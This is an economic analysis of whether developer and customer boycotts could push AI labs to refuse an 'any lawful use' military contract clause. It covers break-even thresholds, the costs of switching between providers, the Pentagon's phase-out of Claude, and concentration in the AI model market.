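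Voice, in the form of a binding shareholder vote, does much better in the model. If most shareholders care even slightly about the social outcome, they vote for the socially best one, because each owns a small share of many firms and loses almost nothing when one firm gives up some profit. But developers have no votes, and outside shareholders in Anthropic will have little voting power. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board.

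The model's small, identical, competing firms don't look much like AI labs. The result for a market with a dominant firm is more favorable to boycotters. If enough people join the boycott, the firm changes, and the boycotters lose nothing in the end because they can go back to buying from it. Enough people have joined when the profit the firm would lose exceeds the cost of changing, and the same comparison applies to a lab with a Pentagon contract.

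### A break-even formula

Consider a lab that must accept or refuse an "any lawful use" clause. All amounts are per year:

- G is the income from the government contract.
- L is the income the lab loses to retaliation if it refuses.
- R is the lab's commercial revenue.
- s is the net share of R that the lab loses if it accepts.
- r is the fraction of that lost revenue that the lab recovers by selling the freed computing capacity to somebody else.

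If the lab refuses, it loses G + L. If it accepts, it loses s × R but wins back the fraction r of it, so its loss is s × R × (1 − r). Assume that every dollar of revenue carries the same profit. Refusing then pays when

s > (G + L) / (R × (1 − r))

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the company's amended filing that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million. That is an annual rate of $67.8 billion. The preliminary figure in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was nearly the same, at $16.8 billion for the quarter.

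OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, a rate of $40 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of September, the annual rate had grown to about $50 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

The table shows the share of commercial revenue a lab would have to lose before refusing became more profitable. It counts the $200 million ceiling of the July 2025 awards as one year's income. The $2 billion for retaliation is an invented figure, included to show how retaliation would affect the result.

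| Assumptions | Anthropic, $67.8bn | OpenAI, $40bn | OpenAI, $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = $200m, L = 0, r = 0 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| G = $200m, L = $2bn, r = 0 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| G = $200m, L = $2bn, r = 0.5 | 6.5% | 11% | 8.8% |
| G = $200m, L = $2bn, r = 0.9 | 32% | 55% | 44% |

The contract itself adds little to the threshold. Even 0.3% overstates its effect, since $200 million was the most the Pentagon might spend over about two years. Nearly all of the threshold comes from the government's power to retaliate and the ease of replacing customers. A lab might also accept the contract because it expects defence to grow into a business worth billions a year, and an expected G of $2.2 billion would raise the threshold as much as the retaliation does.

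The cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claimed, worth about $48 million a year, are 0.12% of $40 billion, which is below every threshold in the table.

Several assumptions behind these numbers are doubtful:

- Equal margins. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's was −109% by 凤凰网's account, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relays the Wall Street Journal's judgement that it "remains far off from profitability". These company-wide margins aren't quite the right numbers, though. A lab that loses a customer saves the cost of running the model for that customer but still has to pay for research and training, so a loss-making lab can lose profit too. Military work probably needs extra security and specialised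 staff, and if it earned half the commercial margin, and the same went for L, every threshold would halve.
- Comparable revenue. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Anthropic's R is therefore somewhat too large in comparison, and its true threshold somewhat higher.
- Everyone can leave. R includes people who pay for a chatbot. Businesses supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, so if only they reacted, OpenAI would have to lose 11% of its business revenue, not 5.5%, to reach the threshold without resale.
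- The lab cares only about profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so its directors have some freedom to refuse a contract at a loss.

### When the lab can resell the capacity

Running a model takes scarce chips. A lab without enough chips to meet demand makes some customers wait or limits how much they can use, so when one leaves, others take up the capacity. In that case r is close to 1 and a boycott costs the lab almost nothing. This is the same leakage as in the pollution model, except that other buyers step in because they were already waiting, not because the price fell.

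Anthropic seems to have been close to this position in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. If a developer had left, Anthropic could have rented a little less of this short-term capacity, and the savings might have covered a good part of the lost revenue.

There are also signs that r may fall. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter after growing by about 144% in the second, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the latest increase. The Straits Times describes OpenAI's price cuts as "aggressive". Labs that cut prices to attract customers presumably aren't turning many away. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, and will have to pay for that capacity once it is running, whether or not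 anyone uses it. A boycott would hurt labs more in a year of spare capacity than it did in 2026.

The formula slightly understates customers' influence here, because it assumes the lab can resell only the capacity that boycotters free. A lab that refuses the clause also frees the capacity that the Pentagon, and any contractors who drop the lab, would have used. If it can resell that just as easily, (1 − r) appears on both sides and cancels, and Anthropic's threshold goes back to 3.2% however scarce chips are. The higher thresholds apply when retaliation does harm that reselling capacity can't offset, such as running up legal bills or frightening investors.

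### Departures minus arrivals

The share s is a net figure, because a lab that accepts the clause may lose developers who object to it and gain others who sell to the government and want a supplier in good standing. If Anthropic accepted, lost 5% of its revenue and gained 2%, s would be 3%, just below the 3.2% threshold. Kindo, the start-up that dropped Claude over the designation, is the kind of customer that might come back. Such customers should be counted in either L or s, because counting them in both would exaggerate the case for accepting.

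Customers who object to all military work also don't count toward s, because they would leave whether the lab accepted the clause or held to narrower limits. Only customers whose decision depends on the clause belong in s. Some of the businesses that began paying Anthropic in March 2026 are probably among them, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

Even a loss big enough to matter could be hard to notice. A loss of $2.2 billion a year is $550 million a quarter, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A boycott that size would have shown up as growth about a tenth slower, which managers could easily have blamed on a rival's new model.

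### Investors and recruits

A small loss of revenue could cause a much larger drop in a lab's valuation. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its share listing. Those valuations are about 25 times OpenAI's annualized September revenue and 21 times Anthropic's. If those ratios held, a lasting loss of $100 million in annual revenue would reduce either company's value by $2 billion or more.

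But the same multiplication applies to G and L, so it doesn't change the break-even point by itself. Investors shift the balance only if they see a trend on one side. They might expect a wave of departures to grow, or expect the government to do something worse after a supply-chain risk designation. The designation is probably easier to notice, because the government announces it and developers mostly leave quietly.

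Pressure from staff may affect a lab's decision more than the loss of customers. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by workers is more likely to succeed than one by consumers when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. A lab can resell computing capacity within days, but it can't replace a senior researcher that quickly. Lost API customers can add to pressure from staff only indirectly, if their reasons for leaving become public and make recruits or employees think less of the lab.

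### Why one small developer has little reason to go first

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 of them brought in more than $10 million each. A developer who spends $100,000 a year accounts for about 0.00015% of the company's revenue. It would take 2,000 such developers to match a $200 million contract and 22,000 to match the $2.2 billion case. But 220 of the largest customers together spend at least $2.2 billion, so a few hundred big companies hold most of the influence.

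The small developer pays the full cost of moving, while any benefit goes to the people the military would otherwise have watched or targeted. Rivals who stay get the better policy without paying to move. If moving costs $20,000 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the lab's decision, it is worthwhile only for a developer who values the change at $2 billion or more. That is about $6 for every American, so a developer who cares about strangers as much as about itself might move. A developer who gives strangers a tenth of that weight (λ = 0.1) would need the change to be worth about $60 to each American.

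Promises to leave are also hard to believe. Broccardo and colleagues note that once a firm has given in, the boycotters are tempted to go back to whatever is cheapest, and a firm that expects this has less reason to give in. It is hard to check whether a small developer has kept its word, but much easier to verify a large company's public commitment. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of Unilever, which announced in June 2020 that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year. A pledge that took effect only once enough developers had signed would address the fear of moving alone, but not the temptation to return.

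Some people will leave because they refuse to take part, whatever effect it has, so the free-rider problem doesn't apply to them. In Baron's theory, even the first to leave have some influence, because others learn from each departure how much people care. A well-known developer who explains its reasons in public may influence far more spending than its own.

### Where the spending goes

A developer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic over the clause shifts revenue from a lab that accepted the clause to one that refused it, so both labs have a reason to notice. If the developer moves to Google instead, OpenAI still loses a customer, but Google learns that the loose wording in its own contract did it no harm. If OpenAI's managers see customers leaving for Google, they will probably conclude that the problem is price or quality.

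If every lab accepts the clause, s falls towards zero for all of them. Hirschman noticed that competing firms can each gain about as many dissatisfied customers as they lose, so none sees a reason to improve. For example, each of three labs could lose 5% of its revenue to the other two without any of them earning less. Customers who leave put pressure on a lab's limits only while at least one good alternative has stricter ones.

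A boycott works most against its own aims when a developer leaves Anthropic over the reported use of its models in Iran and moves to a lab that accepted "any lawful use" terms. That shifts revenue from a lab that refused those terms to one that accepted them. Developers can avoid paying any lab by using an open-weight model, but many would rent the computers to run it from Microsoft or Amazon, which have both accepted similar terms.

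## How hard is it for a developer to change AI provider?

A developer whose product only sends text to a model and shows the reply can often change labs within a few days, but one who has built an agent, a program in which the model works through many steps and operates other software, may need months. The switching cost is the money, time and quality the developer loses in the move. If it is high enough, a lab can safely ignore the developer's threat to leave over a military contract.

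### What has to change

Connecting to the new lab is the easy part of switching. The developer gets a key from the lab and changes the address the product sends its requests to. Labs format requests differently, but several accept OpenAI's format, so this may take an afternoon.

Prompts take longer to adapt. A prompt is the written instruction sent with each request, such as "Summarise this complaint in two sentences and never promise a refund." Developers usually refine prompts by adding a line each time the model gets something wrong. A different model makes different mistakes, so some of those lines become useless and the developer has to write new ones.

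The developer has to test the new model to find the new mistakes. A careful developer keeps a few hundred sample inputs, each with a standard for a good answer, runs the new model on all of them and reads the failures. A developer without such a set has to build one first or learn about the mistakes from customers.

Some developers also pay a lab to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The lab keeps the fine-tuned model on its servers, so a developer who leaves can take the examples but not the model, and has to pay to fine-tune another one. Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model can take it with them because they have its parameters.

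Agents add the most work to a change of provider. The lab may supply the software that decides which step comes next, the storage for long tasks, and ready-made tools for searching files or running code. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists this kind of set-up among the switching costs that protect American labs. Firms also configure coding agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, give them permissions, and build them into the automated systems that test and release software. They would have to repeat much of that work for another lab's agent.

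Agents are also harder to test. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers a single API for models from dozens of labs. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, while people averaged 6 turns and used a tool in 1%. If a new model made one more serious mistake per thousand turns than the old one, about a tenth of 112-turn conversations would contain an extra mistake, compared with fewer than one in a hundred 6-turn conversations.

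A new lab also needs approval. It will receive customers' data, so the firm's security staff have to review it and its lawyers have to agree terms. Many firms must also notify their own customers before a new supplier handles their data. Approval takes about as long for a simple product as for a complicated one. Firms that buy models through a cloud company can skip much of this process, because the cloud company stays the supplier. For example, Microsoft's Azure offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a firm on Azure could change labs without changing its cloud (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

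Finally, the firm may already have committed money. Labs give discounts to customers who buy tokens (the fragments of text labs bill for) in advance, and a firm that leaves early may forfeit what it hasn't used. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up their prepaid tokens, while OpenAI has been more flexible. Customers also lose the least by leaving at that point. Multi-year commitments to a cloud company are a smaller obstacle, since a firm can often spend the money on another lab's model in the same cloud.

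Moving a conversation to a new provider partway through can make the next request much more expensive, but developers can easily avoid this by letting old conversations finish on the old model. Labs store the part of a conversation that a model has already read and charge much less when the product sends it again, but the new lab has nothing stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared sending the same long histories to a DeepSeek model that had them stored and to a Qwen model that did not. The first request to Qwen cost 13 times as much as staying with DeepSeek for a history of 10,000 tokens, and 26 times as much for 200,000. The developer pays this extra cost only once per conversation. When neither provider had anything stored, Qwen was 44 to 47% cheaper.

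### How often customers move

Developers change models often. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, the half-life of an AI model was six weeks. Most traffic ran on models less than two months old.

Many of these moves are probably upgrades within one lab. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models barely changed. Still, frequent upgrades make it easier to change labs. A developer who already has to retest prompts for a new Claude model can run the same tests on a rival's model with little extra work.

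The most reliable data on established firms comes from Azure, and it suggests that few of them split their work between models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models still sent more than 90% of their usage to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure then were OpenAI's, so even a firm that divided its work evenly may have been paying only one lab. However, Azure's records don't show what its customers bought elsewhere, such as Claude through Amazon, so some firms that seem to use one lab may have used two.

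Developers on OpenRouter can change provider more easily than most, because a single API gives them access to every lab's models. Lisk (2026) chose the platform for a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, partly because switching there is technically easy. OpenRouter's users also lean towards young companies and start-ups. Fradkin (2025) found that apps there commonly used several models at once.

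Even so, many developers don't switch. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concluded that users who find a model that suits their work tend to keep it, because they build habits and workflows around it. Users also seem slow to switch between companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, even though they could keep using that model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host whose price rises by 1% loses only about 1.1% of its usage. The estimate is rough because it relies on day-to-day price changes and because OpenRouter's software often picks the host.

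Customers do switch providers when the price difference is large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose open-weight models cost far less. In OpenRouter's 2026 study of 3.13 quadrillion tokens, the share going to open-weight models rose from 31% to 78% between December 2025 and November 2026.

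Most of the growth in open-weight models must have come from work that nobody was doing on a closed model a year earlier, rather than from developers leaving the big American labs. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period. Traffic to closed models, whose makers don't publish the parameters, therefore grew from about 3.7 trillion tokens to about 55 trillion, and those models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending.

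Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* calls for the same caution, because Menlo is an investment firm with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. It reports that Google's share of companies' API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Companies' total spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API income from these companies more than doubled even though its share fell. In a market growing this fast, a lab can lose a lot of share without losing many customers, because customers start their new projects elsewhere. For a developer who objects to a lab's military work, the next project is the easiest one to take to another lab, as there is nothing to rebuild.

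The most recent survey on agents suggests that OpenAI's customers are harder to move than Anthropic's. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported VentureBeat's August 2026 survey of 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 (69%) made them their main platform for running agents, compared with 17 (38%) of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Organisations that used both count in both groups.

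If these were random samples, the margins of error would be about 10 percentage points for OpenAI and 14 for Anthropic, so the gap is probably not just chance. But respondents chose to take part, and as the sample changed over four rounds of the survey, the most popular platform went from Microsoft to Anthropic, back to Microsoft and then to OpenAI. The survey also didn't measure how firms feel about military work. If the gap is real, it makes a boycott of OpenAI in particular harder, because most of the firms that would have to leave have built their agent systems around OpenAI's tools. A firm that keeps Anthropic's tools as a second option can more easily drop them or move more work to them.

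### The Pentagon's move away from Claude

The best-documented case of a large customer leaving a lab over its use limits is the Pentagon, which left because Anthropic's limits were too strict. Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave the department six months to phase Claude out. The military and its contractors had already built Claude into a range of systems, including the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets.

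On 8 June, more than three months into the switch, the department was still testing other labs' models on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the department would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On that schedule, the switch would take about seven months instead of six.

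Michael didn't say what the move cost or whether the 90% referred to systems, users or traffic. He also had an interest in describing the move as a success. He said it had "been great" and that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

Michael said that Palantir's work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", although Maven was one of the most important systems that used it. One likely reason is that Palantir controls the software between the soldiers and the model, so it could replace the model for all of them at once. Systems with separate owners would each need their own changes and tests.

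An official told Vincent anonymously that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official put this down to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which had no API and no access to email, so nobody could build agents on it. The portal had offered Google's Gemini for some time, and it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), but better models would not have solved the official's problem without those connections.

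A software firm could probably switch faster than the Pentagon, because it has far fewer systems and doesn't have to get a model approved for classified networks. But the Pentagon had advantages that most firms lack, such as an order from the president, a large budget and several labs eager to take over the work. Seven months is a reasonable upper estimate for a large organisation determined to leave its provider.

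### What a mid-sized firm would pay

The table shows what it would cost a hypothetical software firm with about 200 employees to move each of its two products separately to another AI provider. Both products use the same lab's models. One summarises support tickets and costs $4,000 a month in API fees. The other is an agent that makes changes in customers' accounts and costs $40,000 a month. A day of an engineer's, lawyer's or security reviewer's time costs the firm $1,000. The amounts are invented, but they should be roughly the right size. The last column is for a firm that has prepared to leave, in ways described below.

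| Item | Ticket summaries | Agent | Agent, prepared firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New connection | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent tools and permissions | – | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Rewriting prompts | $3,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Testing and fixing | $4,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Security and legal review | $20,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Running both models side by side | $4,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
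| Forfeited prepaid tokens | – | $40,000 | – |
| **Total** | **$32,000** | **$220,000** | **$46,000** |

The firm reviews the new lab only once, so moving both products costs $232,000, or 44% of what it pays for AI in a year.

The ticket summaries are technically easy to move, with engineering costs of only $8,000. But the review brings the total cost to eight months of API fees, compared with five and a half for the agent. A small feature at a firm with strict approval rules may therefore stay with its current provider for reasons unrelated to the model.

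Moving the agent to another provider would take 120 days of engineering, or two engineers for about three months. Customers would notice nothing new, so the work is hard to justify to a manager who doesn't share the objection to the military contract. Even if the new lab were 20% cheaper, the firm would save $8,000 a month on the agent and need more than two years to recover the $220,000.

The table leaves out quality, which could easily outweigh everything else. If the firm earns $20 million a year and the new model does the agent's work badly enough to drive away 1% of that revenue, the firm loses another $200,000 a year. If the new model is better, the firm may come out ahead. The firm can't know which until it tests the new model on its own work, so much of the fear of switching comes from not having test results.

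### Making it cheaper to leave

A firm can do most of the work of switching before it decides to leave. It can write a routing layer, software that translates each request for whichever lab the firm has chosen. It can keep the agent's tools and permissions in its own code instead of on a lab's platform, get a second lab approved in advance, and run its tests on that lab's model every month. If it also waits until its prepaid tokens run out, the cost of moving the agent falls from $220,000 to $46,000. Waiting alone saves $40,000 and needs no preparation.

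If the firm spends 20 days on the routing layer, 20 on approving the second lab and two days a month on tests, the preparation costs $64,000 in the first year and $24,000 in each later year. It saves $134,000 when the firm moves the agent, so a firm that prepared only to be able to leave on principle would need a nearly 50% chance of leaving in the first year to break even, and few firms will prepare for that reason alone.

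Developers have other reasons to prepare for a switch, though. A second lab keeps the product running when the first has an outage, and regular tests show when a rival has become better or cheaper. In Marshall's survey, 28% of respondents named inflexibility across models and tools as their main concern about letting a lab control their agents, and another 16% named lock-in. A third of respondents expected to combine a lab's own agent software with outside software by the end of 2026, and 26% expected to rely on a service that the lab manages.

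Renting a routing layer is quicker than building one. OpenRouter charged 5.5% on purchases of credits in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, which would be about $29,000 a year for this firm. But one more company would then be handling customers' data. Either way, a firm that wants to be able to move can't rely too heavily on features that only one lab offers, so its agent may work slightly worse than a rival's that uses them all.

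The preparation also makes a threat to leave more credible. A lab can roughly estimate what a customer would have to rebuild, and it has good reason to doubt that a firm would spend $220,000 on switching because of a clause in the lab's contract with another customer. The threat is much easier to believe if switching costs $46,000, about five weeks of the agent's API fees, particularly if the firm already sends a tenth of its traffic to another lab.

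The lab may well respond with a discount, since a sales team can usually lower the price but can't rewrite a Pentagon contract. A 10% discount on the agent's fees would save the firm $48,000 a year, twice what the tests cost. A developer who wants a policy change has to tell the lab that a discount won't be enough, and then refuse it.

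## Is the market open enough for leaving to matter?

A developer who refuses the discount still needs another provider. Most spending on AI for demanding work goes to Anthropic and OpenAI, and nearly all the labs that might serve as a third choice sell to a military. But customers often switch providers within this small market, and most businesses that pay OpenAI seem to pay Anthropic already.

### Who gets the money

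Two of the most widely quoted surveys come from investors in the labs, and each puts the investor's own lab first. Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic has 55% of companies' API spending in 2026, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% and open-weight models 4%. It combined its own market estimates with a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*), surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026 and found that OpenAI had about 56% of their spending on models (a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*).

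The dates of the surveys don't explain the gap, because Menlo's figure for OpenAI in 2025 was only 27%. Some of the gap must come from what the two firms measured. Menlo's shares cover only API spending, while a16z asked about all spending on models, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Neither survey is a safe basis for estimating the size of any provider's lead.

Ramp, a corporate card company, records what its business customers pay for. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the merged SpaceX and xAI. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*, but it counts a $20 subscription the same as a million-dollar bill. It also misses much of what companies buy through bundles from Microsoft,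 Amazon and Google, a gap that SaaStr's *OpenAI vs Anthropic Ramp data shows 36 vs 12 penetration* noted in the 2025 figures.

Vercel sells a gateway that passes developers' requests to many labs. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July and values every request at the lab's list price, so it ignores discounts.

| What the source counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Open-weight |
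|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4% |
| Large companies' spending on models, January (a16z) | – | 56% | – | – |
| Businesses that paid the lab, October (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | – |
| Main platform for agents, August (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | – |
| Spending through Vercel, July (Vercel) | 65% | – | – | 9% |
| Tokens through Vercel, July (Vercel) | 30% | 13% | 11% | 36% |
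| Tokens through OpenRouter, late November (OpenRouter) | – | – | – | 78% |

Anthropic's share runs from 11% to 65% depending on the measure. Its shares of spending and tokens differ mostly because of price. On Vercel's gateway, an Anthropic token cost on average 4.4 times as much as another lab's. Spending is the better measure of which lab a boycott could hurt, while tokens better measure how much each lab's models are used.

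Coding tools are the most concentrated part of the market. According to Menlo, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24.0 billion of the $34.0 billion that companies spent on AI coding tools this year, or about 70%. Anthropic received more than 80% of what Vercel's customers spent on coding agents, although DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so most of the money is spent in what is nearly a two-company market.

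### How concentrated is that?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. With Menlo's API shares:

- Anthropic: 55² = 3,025
- OpenAI: 31² = 961
- Google: 9² = 81

The squared market shares add up to 4,067. The remaining 5% of the market would add at most 25 points, if one firm held all of it. This makes the market about as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized firms.

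The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) call a market "highly concentrated" if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The threshold was previously 2,500, according to Linklaters' commentary *Out Over Their Skis*. The index for API spending is far above both. In such a market, the agencies are suspicious of a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points. Anthropic, with 55% of sales, would pass that mark by buying a rival with 1% (2 × 55 × 1 = 110).

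The result doesn't depend much on which survey is right. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to take 53% of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,457. Menlo's shares for 2025 give at least 2,770, so by Menlo's numbers the market became much more concentrated in a year.

Measured by tokens instead, the index on Vercel's gateway in July was between 1,800 and 2,000, because DeepSeek had a quarter of the volume and several other labs also had shares. So developers have a fair number of models to choose from if the work is simple enough for a cheap one, but very few if they need the best models.

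### Why a close rival helps

A dissatisfied developer has few other providers to choose from. One who objects to OpenAI's contract and finds that Claude doesn't suit the product is left mainly with Google and SpaceXAI, which have both accepted versions of the "any lawful use" clause.

But each departure hurts more when it goes to the competitor the lab worries about most. By Menlo's numbers, 5% of OpenAI's API revenue is about 1.6% of the whole market. If the customers who bring in that revenue scatter among small providers, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows from 24 points to 25.6. If they all go to Anthropic, it grows to 27.1. OpenAI loses the same revenue either way, but in the second case Anthropic's lead grows about twice as much, and Anthropic has more money to train its next model.

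Many businesses also already pay a rival provider. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI product. If 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, so at least 70% of the businesses paying OpenAI were also paying Anthropic. Many of them may have had only a few subscriptions with one of the two, but moving more work to a provider they already pay is easier than starting with a new one.

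The Information reported that Anthropic's strictness about discounts has already given OpenAI an opening. If enough buyers cared about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, Anthropic's sales staff could use it to win customers.

There is good evidence that customers leave in large numbers over price and quality. Google's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. In the last month of that period, its share fell from 24.0% to 10.7% while total volume grew by 59%, so Google's own volume shrank by about 29%. In Menlo's data, by contrast, Google's share of API spending fell, but growth in the market more than offset the decline. Most of the token share Google lost on Vercel went to DeepSeek.

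Signs that business customers weigh military policy are harder to find. SpaceXAI gained 2.2 points on Ramp's index in October, by far the most of any lab, and Ramp ranked it as the fastest-growing software company in its data. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to make the market a three-way race. If that happens, the third competitor will be a lab that accepted the Pentagon's terms and grew because of a good coding product and a popular agent.

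A lab with a sought-after model can also replace the customers it loses. US export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. When it returned on 1 July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. This is probably an extreme case, because Fable 5 was a new model with few settled customers.

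Spending is also concentrated in a small share of buyers. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. The median firm in that top 1% spends about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Most of the top 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. That might help a boycott, since companies this similar could adopt a shared norm fairly quickly.

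### Is there a lab without military customers?

None of the labs that make the strongest models seems to refuse all military and intelligence work. Even Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon work, had wanted to keep that work, subject to its two limits, and it still allows foreign intelligence uses by contract.

Switching to a foreign provider doesn't help much. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading European lab, in January 2026. Reuters reported that the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle in 2025 that ran on DeepSeek's models. A US official also told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. That claim deserves some caution because Washington is keen to discourage the use of Chinese models, but the vehicle was on public display.

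Developers who object to all military work therefore have no leading lab to support. Those who object only to mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons can still choose among the labs, because the labs' limits on those uses differ.

### The cloud companies are on both sides

If a developer on Microsoft's Azure switches from GPT to Claude in protest, OpenAI loses a customer but Microsoft does not. Amazon and Google both resell Claude and rent Anthropic the computers that run it. All three cloud companies have accepted the Pentagon's terms for their own services.

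The cloud companies also own parts of the labs:

- **Microsoft** held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025. A month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.
- **Amazon** had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.
- **Google** owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or a board seat, according to court filings that The New York Times obtained.

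These stakes have since changed. *Anthropic Now Owns 40% Of Enterprise LLM Spend* (RAXXO Studios, 2026), a post on a blog for independent developers, reports new commitments to Anthropic of up to 40 billion from Google and up to 25 billion from Amazon. It gives both figures in euros, probably a mistake for dollars, and it is a weak source for sums this large.

The cloud companies lose less from a boycott when they own part of the company developers switch to. If a developer moves from Gemini to Claude because of Google's Pentagon contract, and a dollar of revenue adds the same value to either company, Google's 14% stake in Anthropic would recover 14 cents of every dollar of value Google lost. Google would also receive whatever Anthropic pays it for computing. It would still lose most of the dollar, so the developer's move isn't pointless.

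Competition authorities in the US and Europe have examined these ties. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exclusive treatment. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers and could give the investor sensitive information about the lab's technology and business. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

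The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked a narrower question, whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could investigate. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside its powers, mainly because Anthropic's UK sales were too small. It also decided that year that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not taken control of it. The CMA closed all three cases without ruling on whether the partnerships harm competition.

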